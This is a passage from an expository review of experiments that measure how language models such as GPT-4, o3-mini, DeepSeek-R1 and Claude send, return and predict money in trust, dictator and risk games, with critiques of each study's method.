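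People rarely play this way. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment for students, reports that 30 of the 32 senders passed some money and that the average was $5.16. Senders who passed $5 got back $7.17 on average, but the average return across all senders was $4.56, slightly less than they sent.

### What else the amount can reflect

A sender may simply want to give the other player money. The dictator game tests for this by removing the receiver's decision. The sender, called the dictator, gives away any amount and can get nothing back. *Benevolent Dictators? (2025)* argues that any gift must reflect motives such as generosity or fairness, because the recipient has no say in the outcome. If the experimenter triples the gift, the only difference from the trust game is the chance of repayment. In one such experiment by the economist James Cox, people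 sent $6.00 of their $10 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, so hope of repayment accounts for the $2.40 difference.

Subtraction is a rough method, because a player can have several motives at once. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, had 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States play both games, and asked the senders how much they expected back. The students sent 45% of their money in the trust game and 24% in the tripled dictator game. Expected returns explained most of the variation in what they sent, but those who gave more as dictators also sent more in the trust game. Only 36% of those who sent anything expected to make a profit, and 38% expected a loss. A few senders gave less in the trust game than in the dictator game, which subtraction would count as negative trust.

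In *Does the Trust Game Measure Trust?*, Brülhart and Usunier (2012) found that senders did not give more to poor receivers than to rich ones. They should have if generosity were their main motive, so the result supports the usual interpretation that the amount sent reflects trust.

Sending money is also a bet, so a bold sender might send more than a cautious one with the same opinion of the receiver. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010) note in *Distinguishing trust from risk* that risk attitudes could distort the results in this way. But when Ashraf and colleagues had students also choose between gambles and sure amounts, how cautious they were did not predict how much they sent. In *Trust and risk revisited*, Fairley, Sanfey and colleagues find no clear evidence of a link in earlier research either, and argue that handing control to a person differs from handing it to a randomising device.

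Researchers disagree about whether people would rather take a risk on another person or on chance. One well-known experiment suggested that people are especially averse to betrayal and so want better odds from a person than from a machine. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*, cite several of their own studies in which people took more risk with a person than with a gamble.

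Another possibility is that a language model that sends half is repeating the typical outcome from its training text. Thousands of experiments have used the trust game, and the training text may include many summaries of their results. Berg and colleagues ran a similar test on people by showing 28 new senders a summary of the first 32 pairs' decisions. According to EconPort, the new senders passed $5.36 on average. Half of them chose exactly $5 or $10, compared with 11 of the original 32, though the increase was not statistically significant.

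### Real tokens for text-davinci-003

An early test of a language model's trust used real money. In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, to write A or B. If it wrote B, Johnson would buy a stated number of tokens from OpenAI to use its services. If it wrote A, Johnson would buy anywhere from none to three times that number, so writing A meant trusting Johnson to spend more than required. The test comprised 110 games, with stakes from $5.30 to $16.20 in steps of 10 cents, and Johnson paid with personal funds.

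The experiment had three other versions. In one, a randomising device instead of Johnson would set the number of tokens if the model answered A. The other two repeated the human and random versions as imaginary offers, with no purchase. Johnson and Obradovich ran everything twice, first typing the questions by hand, then automating them with more uniform wording.

| Version | A chosen, first experiment (of 110) | A chosen, second experiment (of 110) |
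|---|---|---|
| Johnson decides, real purchase | 103 | 77 |
| Johnson decides, hypothetical | 26 | 45 |
| Random device decides, real purchase | 0 | 0 |
| Random device decides, hypothetical | 10 | 3 |

In the random version, A would be worth 1.5 times as much as B on average if the device picked evenly from the range, yet the model never chose A when the purchase was real. A preference for the letter A or for uncertainty therefore cannot explain why it chose A so often when Johnson decided.

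Johnson and Obradovich conclude that the model trusted more when it faced real incentives. That is harder to accept. People respond to real payments because they keep the money, but text-davinci-003 received only text, and its parameters stayed the same whether or not Johnson bought any tokens. Johnson was still buying them when the paper came out, but the model would have behaved the same way if the promise had been a lie. The experiment therefore compared a plain offer with one that began "Imagine that I hypothetically will buy".

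Other details suggest that the wording mattered more than the money. The size of the stakes had no detectable effect in any version. The gap between the real and the hypothetical offer fell from 70 percentage points in the first experiment to 29 in the second, after modest changes to the questions and how they were asked. The prompt also left out that Johnson would save money by buying fewer tokens, so the model may not have been responding to a conflict of interest.

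### Fifty-three invented people

Xie, Chen and colleagues brought the experiment closer to the original game in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024). They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background, and told each model to forget that it was an AI and answer as the persona it was given. They tested GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5, and the small open models Llama 2 and Vicuna, all at temperature 1. Each persona had 10 dollars and could send any part of it to an anonymous player.

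Nearly all the models sent money. GPT-4's personas sent $6.90 on average, a little more than the $6.00 that Cox's human participants sent. The smallest Vicuna model sent the most, and one version of GPT-3.5 sent the least.

GPT-4 sent almost as much in the dictator game, where the partner cannot send anything back. Its average fell from $6.90 in the trust game to $6.30, while people's fell from $6.00 to $3.60. Xie and colleagues regard GPT-4's drop as evidence that it anticipates repayment as people do, but the drop was only a quarter the size of people's, and generosity would explain most of what GPT-4 sent.

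The statistical evidence for the drop is also weak, because its p-value is 0.05 in one of nine one-sided tests, and the calculation counts personas of one model as separate participants. Describing the other player as female raised the average amount GPT-4 sent by $0.55, almost as much as the possibility of repayment did.

Most of the personas seem to be nice people, which may have encouraged giving. The published examples include a compassionate pediatrician, a chef who loves to host dinners and a police officer with a strict code of ethics. As in Song and colleagues' simulated surveys, the result shows how a model portrays other people.

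### Known odds and repeated rounds

To test for sensitivity to risk, Xie and colleagues gave the models the odds that the partner would cooperate. A player who declined to trust got 10 dollars. A player who trusted got 15 if the partner cooperated and 8 if not. With a probability p of cooperation, trusting pays more on average when

15p + 8(1 − p) > 10

which means when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. As p rose from 0.1 to 1, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 trusted more often, as people do, and GPT-4's curve was the closest to the human one. Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version showed no such trend. Any model that can compare two expected values would pass this test, so it demonstrates attention to the odds more than anything specific to trust.

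In a matching version, chance decided instead of the partner. The model was told that the other player could make no decisions, but was still asked at the end of the prompt whether it would trust that player. This makes the version a poor test of whether the model treats a person differently from a machine.

Another pair of games compared trust and risk-taking more directly. The player could take a sure 5 dollars or accept a 46% chance of 10 dollars, which is worth 4.60 on average. Among GPT-4's personas, 72% accepted the risk when the outcome depended on a person, compared with 21% when it was a plain gamble. Among humans, the figures were 54% and 29%. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to a "prosocial preference", a greater willingness to take risks with people.

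Generosity could produce the same gap, because accepting benefits another player in the version with a person but not in the plain gamble. That player gets either 10 or 20 dollars if the sender accepts, and nothing if the sender declines.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), a later study, avoids this problem by showing a model the same record of past returns and telling it that either a person or a random device would decide the next one. In both cases, the money not returned went to another player. The study tested two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B, one trained further on documents about helpful users of AI and the other on documents about exploitative ones. When the record showed poor returns, the first version sent $4.30 of its $10 to a person and $5.40 to the device, while the second sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to the device. Neither version favoured the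 person, even when the record was good. Both had unusual training, so GPT-4's preference may still have been real, but testing for it required a control like this one.

Xie and colleagues also had pairs of personas play repeated rounds, with the same model in both roles. They looked for three patterns they had noticed in human games: the receiver usually returned more than the sender had passed, the returned share stayed fairly stable, and the amounts did not swing wildly from round to round. Of GPT-4's 16 pairs, 14 showed the first pattern, 14 the second and all 16 the third. For GPT-3.5 the counts were 10, 9 and 7. GPT-4 was clearly steadier, but the human games varied a good deal, and a program that always sent half would score perfectly on steadiness.

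### Stated reasons as evidence

A model could send a positive amount at random, so Xie and colleagues had each model write out its persona's beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. One GPT-4 persona expressed a "strong belief in the goodness of humanity" and sent all 10 dollars. Another, an analyst, noted that the other player was a stranger and sent 5. In the dictator game, a persona wrote about fairness and kindness instead of faith in people. Xie and colleagues infer that the amounts followed from the written reasoning and were not random.

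The examples make pure randomness unlikely for GPT-4, but they are weaker evidence that it was reasoning about trust. A language model continues its own text, so an amount that follows a paragraph about the goodness of humanity will probably be large, whatever produced the paragraph. The persona may have determined both the paragraph and the amount. The researchers also selected the examples, choosing one persona that sent a lot and one that sent less. A few examples in which the reasons match the amounts can't show how closely the two agree across all 53 personas.

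When repayment became impossible, GPT-4's stated reasons changed from faith in the partner to fairness, but the amount it sent fell by only 60 cents. If GPT-4 had been sending money because it had faith in the partner, the amount should have fallen further. A better test would be to edit the stated reasons, keep everything else the same and see whether the amount changes.

### ChatGPT and 88,595 players

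*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024) used a much larger human sample of 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played economic games on a classroom platform between 2015 and 2023. The researchers gave similar instructions to two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they call ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4. Each version played every role in six games at least 30 times. The games included the trust and dictator games, each with an imaginary 100 dollars. The main tests gave the models no persona beyond the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant.

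Mei and colleagues do not list the average amounts sent, but these can be calculated from the payoffs they report. A sender who passes x dollars keeps 100 − x, and the receiver gets 3x. Together they have 100 + 2x dollars, however much the receiver returns. People's combined payoff was $187.36, so they must have sent (187.36 − 100) / 2 = $43.68 on average. The table gives the results for all three.

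| Player | Given in the dictator game | Sent in the trust game |
|---|---|---|
| People | $26 | $44 |
| ChatGPT-4 | $50 | $46 |
| ChatGPT-3 | $35 | $36 |

These figures contradict a caption in the article, which describes both chatbots as sending more than people. Only ChatGPT-4 did.

People sent 18 dollars more in the trust game, where the experimenter tripled the money and the partner could repay it, than in the dictator game. Neither chatbot's amount changed much. This comparison is less well controlled than Xie and colleagues' because the gift in this dictator game was not tripled, but it also suggests that GPT-4's transfers are more like a fair split than an investment.

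Mei and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that, across all the games, the chatbots behaved as if they weighted their own payoff and their partner's equally, while people gave their own payoff slightly more weight, at 0.6. This explanation doesn't fit the sender's choices in the trust game well. Every dollar sent adds 2 dollars to the total, so a player who weighted both payoffs equally would send all 100 dollars, but ChatGPT-4 usually sent half.

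### "Indistinguishable from a random human"

For each game, Mei and colleagues had a program draw one of ChatGPT-4's answers and one person's answer, then check which was more common among people. The program did this 10,000 times. Nobody talked to the chatbot or tried to guess what it was, so describing its behaviour as "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" sounds stronger than what they tested.

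ChatGPT-4 passed the test because its answer was, on average, more common than a person's in 45% of comparisons and less common in 31%, with ties in the rest. ChatGPT-3 failed because its answer was more common in 30% and less common in 45%. In comparisons between two people, each person's answer was the more common one about 40% of the time.

A program can do this by always giving the most popular answer. Suppose that 40% of people send 50 dollars, 30% send nothing and 30% send everything. A program that sends 50 every time wins 60% of its comparisons and ties the other 40%. But anyone who saw 100 of its answers in a row would know they did not come from 100 different people. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a judge who knew the chatbot's habits could pick it out this way.

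A model can also come close to the human average and still make choices that few people make. As the sender in the trust game, ChatGPT-4 lost 65% of its comparisons, although its average was within 3 dollars of people's. People tend to send either a lot or a little, so the middle amount that ChatGPT-4 preferred was fairly unusual.

In a follow-up, *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral on the same six games. They also compared whole distributions of answers by measuring how far one set would have to shift to match another. No model came close to reproducing the spread of human answers. The nearest was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, probably because its answers were more varied than those of its successors.

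### Half of the money, from five companies

In the follow-up, the companies' leading models of mid-2024 sent almost identical amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent an average of $53.20 out of $100, and Gemini 1.5 Pro sent an average of $51.20. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 mostly sent exactly $50. Most of the models also gave $50 in the dictator game, which doesn't involve trust.

Such agreement could come from a shared norm of equal division, the published average of about half, or a preference for the middle of any range. The prompt may also have contributed, because the follow-up reused prompts from Mei and colleagues. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) reworded seven economic games, including the trust game, without changing the payoffs. A rule that described a model's choices in some wordings was often less accurate at predicting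 its choices in another.

The pattern did not last in every model family either. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT (2025)* reports a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models.

### Opening boxes

The six games also included one about risk. In the bomb risk game, the player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box earns a point, but one of them hides a bomb that wipes out everything. As with the balloon, the average payoff is highest halfway, at 25 points for 50 boxes. With the coefficient r from the price lists, and r below 1, the best number of boxes, k, becomes

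k = 100 × (1 − r) / (2 − r)

so a player with an r of 0.5 opens 33 boxes.

Mei and colleagues found that both versions of ChatGPT mostly opened 50 boxes. People varied more, and one distinct group opened only one box. After a bomb went off in one round, ChatGPT-3 opened fewer boxes in the next, although the rounds were independent. People did the same to a lesser extent. ChatGPT-4 still mostly opened 50, though its choices varied somewhat more.

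By mid-2024 the leading models differed widely in how many boxes they opened. Xie, Liu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 usually opened 50, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 35 (an r of about 0.45) and GPT-4o only 14 (about 0.84). GPT-4o's choice would earn about 12 points on average, less than half the average available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened fewer than 50 boxes in 44% of runs and more than 50 in 46%, so its average would not show that it was risk-averse in some runs and risk-seeking in others. Within the GPT-4 series, a newer version was more cautious than an older one.

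Choosing 50 is weaker evidence of risk neutrality than it seems, because 50 is also the middle of the range. A model that picks the midpoint when unsure, as Chen and colleagues suspected of GPT-3.5, would look perfectly risk-neutral here and moderately trusting in the trust game.

The two games together give evidence that willingness to gamble did not determine how much a model sent. GPT-4o was much less willing to gamble than Llama 3.1, opening less than a third as many boxes, but both usually sent 50 dollars.

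## Trustworthiness: what models return and what they expect of others

In the trust game, trustworthiness is the share of the money received that the receiver returns. A receiver who gets 15 dollars and returns 6 has a trustworthiness of 6/15, or 40%. The sender chooses an amount before seeing this share, so must rely on a belief about it. Researchers need to measure a model's trustworthiness separately from its expectations of others, because a model that returns half of what it receives may still predict that strangers will keep everything.

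### When sending pays

Suppose a sender with 10 dollars passes x dollars and expects the receiver to return a fraction f of the tripled amount. The sender then ends with

10 − x + 3fx = 10 + (3f − 1)x

If the receiver returns a fraction f of the tripled amount, each dollar sent changes the sender's total by 3f − 1 dollars, which is a gain only if f is above one third. At f = 0.4, sending $5 leaves the sender with $11, and sending all $10 leaves $12. At f = 0.3, the totals are $9.50 and $9. A sender who cares only about average winnings should therefore send everything when expecting more than a third back, and nothing when expecting less. Many models send half, which such a sender would have no reason to do.

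People return 37.2% on average, close to this threshold, according to a meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin. At that rate, sending all 10 dollars earns an average profit of only $1.16, and a sender who expects slightly less back should send nothing. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses the meta-analysis as its human benchmark.

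Models can also send little money while predicting a profitable return. Kumar and colleagues asked models how much they would send and, in a separate prompt, how much they would expect back from sending all 10 dollars. Two versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B, trained further on different descriptions of AI users, predicted returns of $12.60 and $13.20. They sent an unfamiliar person only $3.40 and $1.10, respectively, so the version with the higher prediction sent less. The study's two versions of Qwen3-32B both predicted about $15 from an AI user with a record of generous returns, yet one sent $8.60 and the other $3.70. A small transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model expects the receiver to return little.

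### ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard as receivers

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (now Gemini) play both sender and receiver, using the chatbots' public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points, and the sender could pass 0, 4, 8 or 12. In a single round, all three chatbots sent about half, as people did. ChatGPT-4 returned about 32%, Bard about 27% and Claude about 23%, compared with 17% for people.

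These percentages can't be compared directly with the 37% in the meta-analysis, because the receiver could also give away their own 12 points, and Ou and colleagues measured returns as a share of everything the receiver held. If the sender passes 8 points, the receiver holds 12 + 24 = 36 and must return 8 of them, or 22%, for the sender to break even. The sender would get back about 6 points at the average human rate, between 11 and 12 at ChatGPT-4's rate, and just over 8 at Claude's.

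The human figures come from 82 women who had taken part in an experiment on testosterone, so 17% may not be typical of people in general. The standard deviation of the women's responses was also about twice that of each chatbot's responses.

People were more generous when they knew they would play six rounds with the same partner, which makes sense because a receiver who returns a lot can hope for larger transfers later. In the first of the six rounds, human receivers returned 34%, twice as much as in the single-round game. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, but Bard and Claude returned only about 18% and 21%, both less than in the single-round game. As senders, people and Claude passed more than 60% of their points, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard stayed at about half.

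Telling the chatbots to play as selfish or unselfish people changed the results 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching from one chatbot to another. In the single-round game, ChatGPT-4 returned 7% as a selfish player and 50% as an unselfish one, and Claude returned 0% and 38%. Ou and colleagues divided the human participants by how much they had given in a dictator game. The least generous returned 18% and the most generous 20%, a much smaller difference than the chatbots portrayed. However, the human participants were not told to act selfishly, and people might also exaggerate if asked to play a part.

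### Unstable interactive reasoning

Ou and colleagues use "interactive reasoning" to mean responding to the rules of the game and to the partner's behavior. People do this when they return more in a repeated game and when they reward generosity. When a human receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the sender passed about 14 points more in the next round, and when the sender passed 10 points more, the receiver returned about 3 points more.

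The chatbots mostly lacked such responses, and those that appeared were often not reproducible. Ou and colleagues tested this with a version of the game in which a die roll after each round could end it early. The incentive to build trust is similar in both versions, so a stable way of reasoning should appear in both. Bard returned slightly more after larger transfers in the ordinary repeated game, but less in the die version. Claude, when told to be selfish, sent 66% of its points in the ordinary version and 18% in the die version. Ou and colleagues conclude that the occasional signs of interactive reasoning were probably random.

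Some results were not random. As a sender without a persona, Claude passed less after a generous return in both versions, a fairly stable pattern but the opposite of what people do. ChatGPT-4 also responded to its partner more consistently when it was given a selfish or unselfish role.

Ou and colleagues had each chatbot play against itself, supplying both players' moves for 30 single-round games or five repeated games per request. This may be closer to writing an account of a typical game than to dealing with a partner.

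In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. A model that plays itself may never propose a low offer, which leaves its response to one untested. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) therefore gave 12 open models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. In one version, a responder who refused received 40 points, so one who wanted as many points as possible should have refused any lower offer. Only one model set its minimum at 40. A similar series of transfers in the trust game would show how much a receiver returns for each amount, regardless of how it behaves as a sender.

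Bin Tareaf also found that models resembled people mainly at the start. When players contributed to a shared pool over ten rounds, eight of 11 models came close to people's first contribution, but none matched people's last. This agrees with the results for ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, which played most like people when making the opening transfer in a single-round game.

### Senders facing a programmed receiver

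*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* used a simpler partner, a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled money. Six models played ten rounds as the sender, with 10 dollars in each round. The models came from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, or were derived from DeepSeek's models. The prompt described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant. It also gave the number of rounds remaining with the same receiver and the average amounts sent and returned so far.

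The study reports each model's winnings as a share of the most it could have won, which lets us calculate the average transfer. When half comes back, each dollar sent adds 50 cents to the $100 that a sender would have after ten rounds of sending nothing. DeepSeek-R1, told to maximise profit, won 90% of the possible $150, or $135, so it must have sent $70 in total, or $7 per round. The table gives averages calculated this way, which are accurate to about 15 cents.

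| Model | Profit-maximizing, 0% returned | Profit-maximizing, 50% returned | Profit-maximizing, 100% returned | Helpful, 50% returned | Risk-seeking, 0% returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $2.60 | $4.90 | $4.80 | $4.90 | $5.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.60 | $4.90 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $4.00 |
| o1-mini | $0 | $0 | $0 | $6.70 | $8.70 |
| o3-mini | $0 | $0 | $1.00 | $9.40 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.70 | $7.00 | $6.30 | $9.10 | $4.30 |
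| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | $0.30 | $7.30 | $7.80 | $8.80 | $2.40 |

The "collapse" of trust refers to OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, the newer GPT models in the study. Told to maximise profit, o1-mini sent nothing even to the receiver that would have returned everything, so it finished with 100 dollars when it could have had 300. The older GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini sent about half of their money to a receiver that returned some. Both DeepSeek models adjusted to their partner. They sent more than the older GPT models to receivers that returned some, and very little to the one that kept everything.

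A sender that starts by sending nothing cannot make this adjustment, because it never finds out what the receiver would do. In a later round, o3-mini cited the record of zero transfers and zero returns as a reason to keep sending nothing. But the receiver had never had any money to return, so the record was not evidence of how it would behave.

### Distrust or the textbook solution

For selfish players, the textbook solution is to send nothing, whether the game lasts one round or ten. The last round is effectively a single game, so the receiver would keep everything and the sender would send nothing. The receiver therefore has no reputation to protect in round nine and would keep everything then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round.

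The newer GPT models' stated reasoning resembles part of this argument. In one excerpt, which the main text attributes to o1-mini and the appendix to o3-mini, the model describes returning nothing as the receiver's best strategy and concludes that any transfer would only reduce its own payment. The model also calls the exchange a "one-shot game", although the prompt specified several rounds with the same receiver. It therefore applied the single-round solution without working through the repeated game.

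The textbook solution of sending nothing makes sense only if the sender is almost certain that the receiver is selfish, and ordinary doubt about a stranger is not enough. Suppose a sender tries $1 in the first round. If nothing comes back, the sender stops and has lost $1. If half comes back, the sender passes all $10 in each of the other nine rounds and ends with 10.50 + 9 × 15 = $145.50, a gain of $45.50 over sending nothing. If these are the only two kinds of receiver and neither changes its behaviour, the test is worthwhile if the chance of meeting one who returns half is above 1/46.5, or about 2%.

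o3-mini's behavior under the other instructions is further evidence against general distrust. As a "helpful" assistant, it sent $9.40 per round to the receiver that returned half. When told to be "risk-seeking", it sent all $10 in every round to a receiver that never returned any. Changing one word in the prompt switched it between two fixed strategies. The simplest explanation is that o3-mini treated "profit-maximizing" as an instruction to play the textbook solution, which assumes that the receiver is selfish too. However, another excerpt refers to having no history with the receiver and no way to verify how much it would return, which is closer to ordinary caution.

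The amount DeepSeek-R1 sent depended heavily on the kind of receiver it assumed. In one first-round transcript, it worked out the one-third threshold itself, recalled that people in trust game experiments often return between a third and a half, and sent all 10 dollars. In another transcript for the same situation, it assumed a selfish receiver and sent nothing. It was also unsure whether it would meet the same person in each round, perhaps because the prompt described the players as randomly matched. The study interprets DeepSeek's reasoning as forward planning and early signs of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. However, the decision to send 10 dollars relied heavily on recalled experimental results.

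### Newer models

Some newer OpenAI models show low trust even without an instruction to maximise profit. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games without such an instruction. The three trust games were Berg and colleagues' original, a ten-round version, and a game in which an employer sets a wage and a worker chooses how hard to work. On an index of trusting behaviour from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano scored lowest at 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 highest at 0.66.

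The company averages were much closer together, at 0.57 for Anthropic's six models, 0.44 for Google's six and 0.40 for OpenAI's eight. Without GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's average would be about 0.45, so the collapse did not affect all of OpenAI's models. GPT-5 Nano's written reasoning also fits the textbook explanation. Across all the games, it used "optimal" and "equilibrium" about ten times as often as "trust", while Claude Opus 4.6 used "trust" more often than either of the other two words.

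Trust and cooperation did not always go together. Llama 3.3 70B had a trust score of 0.59, above Anthropic's average, but cooperated only 20% of the time in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each does better in a single round by defecting.

Affonso's published tables do not give returns by model, so they show little about trustworthiness. The last round of the cooperation games gives a hint, because a player can defect without later consequences, just as a receiver can keep the money in a single trust game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but in no last rounds. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. It is unknown whether Gemini 3 Pro would also keep all the money as a receiver. The larger models played each game only once against each programmed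 opponent, so the figures for individual models are imprecise.

### Expectations from iterated learning

Yan, Zhu and Zhu tried to measure what share 20 models expect the other player to return. They used iterated learning, a method that psychologists developed for people. A learner sees a small amount of data and makes an estimate, which a program uses to generate the data for the next learner. After many repetitions, the estimates no longer depend on the starting data and instead reflect the learners' prior, which is what they assumed before seeing any data.

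The researchers began each chain with a return share they chose, from 10% to 90%. A program then simulated five exchanges in which senders passed 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars. Tripling gave the five receivers 75 dollars in total, and each dollar went back with a probability equal to the current share. Yan and colleagues prompted the model to imagine being a researcher in behavioural economics, showed it the five exchanges and asked what fraction the next receiver would return. The model's answer became the new share, and the program simulated five new exchanges. The researchers repeated this 30 times per chain and ran 270 chains per model.

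The starting share loses its influence because every answer combines the data with the model's prior. Suppose the prior has an average of m and counts for as much as n dollars of evidence. If Y of the 75 dollars came back, a learner who combines the two correctly estimates

(nm + Y) / (n + 75)

With m = 0.4 and n = 25, about 67.5 dollars come back in the first step of a chain that starts at 90%, so the next estimate is (10 + 67.5) / 100, or 77.5%. The two after that are about 68% and 61%. The gap to 40% shrinks by a quarter with each step, and after 20 steps it is below 0.2 percentage points. The real chains also settled within about 20 steps.

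The chains therefore give a good estimate of the average that a model expects, provided it weighs evidence roughly in this way. Their spread is harder to interpret, because the usual proof that such chains recover the whole prior depends on the learner drawing each answer at random from its updated beliefs. But Yan and colleagues treat the answer as the average of those beliefs. If the model always gave exactly that average, the standard deviation in the example would be about a third too small.

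### How close the models came to people

Yan and colleagues compared the models' distributions with the human meta-analysis by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. GPT-4.1 came closest of the 20 models, at 0.130. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people give. Since the human average is less than 4 percentage points above the one-third threshold, even a small downward shift could make sending unprofitable. The estimates for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks, perhaps because these models switched between two typical kinds of receiver.

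The prompt asked for a prediction about an economics experiment, so a model could match people by recalling the published average. The human distribution shows the averages of different experiments, which have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Individual receivers vary much more, with some returning nothing and others half.

To check whether the estimates also explain behaviour, Yan and colleagues put GPT-4.1 in the receiver's place. It saw one past exchange, received a transfer and decided how much to return. They then predicted its returns by combining the past exchange with each of three priors. The table shows the prediction error, as a root-mean-square deviation in the share returned, and the correlation between predicted and actual returns.

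| Prior | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Every share equally likely | 0.161 | 0.794 |
| Human meta-analysis | 0.127 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1's own chains | 0.119 | 0.823 |

GPT-4.1's own chains predicted best, but the human prior did almost as well. The check shows that a prior in this region is better than none, but it is weak evidence that the chains captured something specific to GPT-4.1. It also does not establish that the other models would return what they predict others will return.

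GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on who had sent the money. When Yan and colleagues described the sender as a particular public figure or member of a profession, the average predicted return ranged from 30% to 45%. In a separate test, they varied the sender's warmth and competence. The predicted return was about 18% for a sender with neither quality, 20% for a competent but cold one, 35% for a warm but incompetent one, and 45% for one with both. At these rates, sending money would be unprofitable for both of the cold senders.

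## Reasoning models and conversational models compared

In the trust games, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 often worked out the game-theoretic solution before sending money. Models that reason through a problem also choose differently on gambles from models that answer at once. It is less clear whether this difference comes from their training, the reasoning itself or a tendency to recognise a familiar kind of test.

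### Intuitive mistakes disappear

An early sign of change came from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like the bat-and-ball problem that GPT-3 failed. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 new puzzles of this kind and gave them to people and ten OpenAI models. One type asks when a cave was half full if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills it in 60 days. The answer is 59 days, but 30 comes to mind first.

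| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive mistake |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave nonsensical answers, so the intuitive mistakes appeared as models improved and then vanished as they improved further.

Both versions of ChatGPT were conversational models, but they wrote out some working in most of their answers. When Hagendorff and colleagues demanded the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 88%, so written working cannot fully explain the improvement. The researchers compare the rest of the improvement to the intuition people build through practice. In support, they gave text-davinci-003 solved examples before each puzzle, and on one type of puzzle two examples raised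 its accuracy from 2% to 92%. That type can be solved by repeating a number from the question, so a high score may also mean that the model has picked up the format.

### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues compared reasoning and conversational models directly. They tested 20 models, six of them intermediate training versions of Olmo 3, and paid 360 people in the United States to answer questions about the same gambles. All the questions were based on three pairs of gambles.

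| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | A sure 3,500 | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains. The researchers varied the order of the options, the kind of answer requested and how the odds were presented, which produced 324 questions per model. For each question, they recorded how often a model chose a given option, then correlated these rates between models. They also compared every model with "economicus", an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value.

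The leading companies' models formed two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, all reasoning models, had correlations with economicus of 0.86 to 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5. Correlations between models in the same group were above 0.8, while those between models in different groups were typically about 0.6 or lower. The two groups remained when the opening words of the prompt were changed.

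Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models were further away. But people had a correlation of only 0.14 with economicus, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. The reasoning models could look more human on a different selection of gambles. The 324 questions are also built from only three underlying choices, so the study is much stronger evidence that two groups exist than of how they would differ on gambles in general.

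### Order, losses and explanations

Ge and colleagues measured how much the order of the options affected each model's choices. They compared how often a model chose an option when it came first and when it came second, then subtracted the average gap from 1. For example, a model that picks an option 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second has a gap of 0.6, so it scores 0.4 on that question. The reasoning models scored close to 1, meaning order had little effect on them, while it strongly influenced the conversational models.

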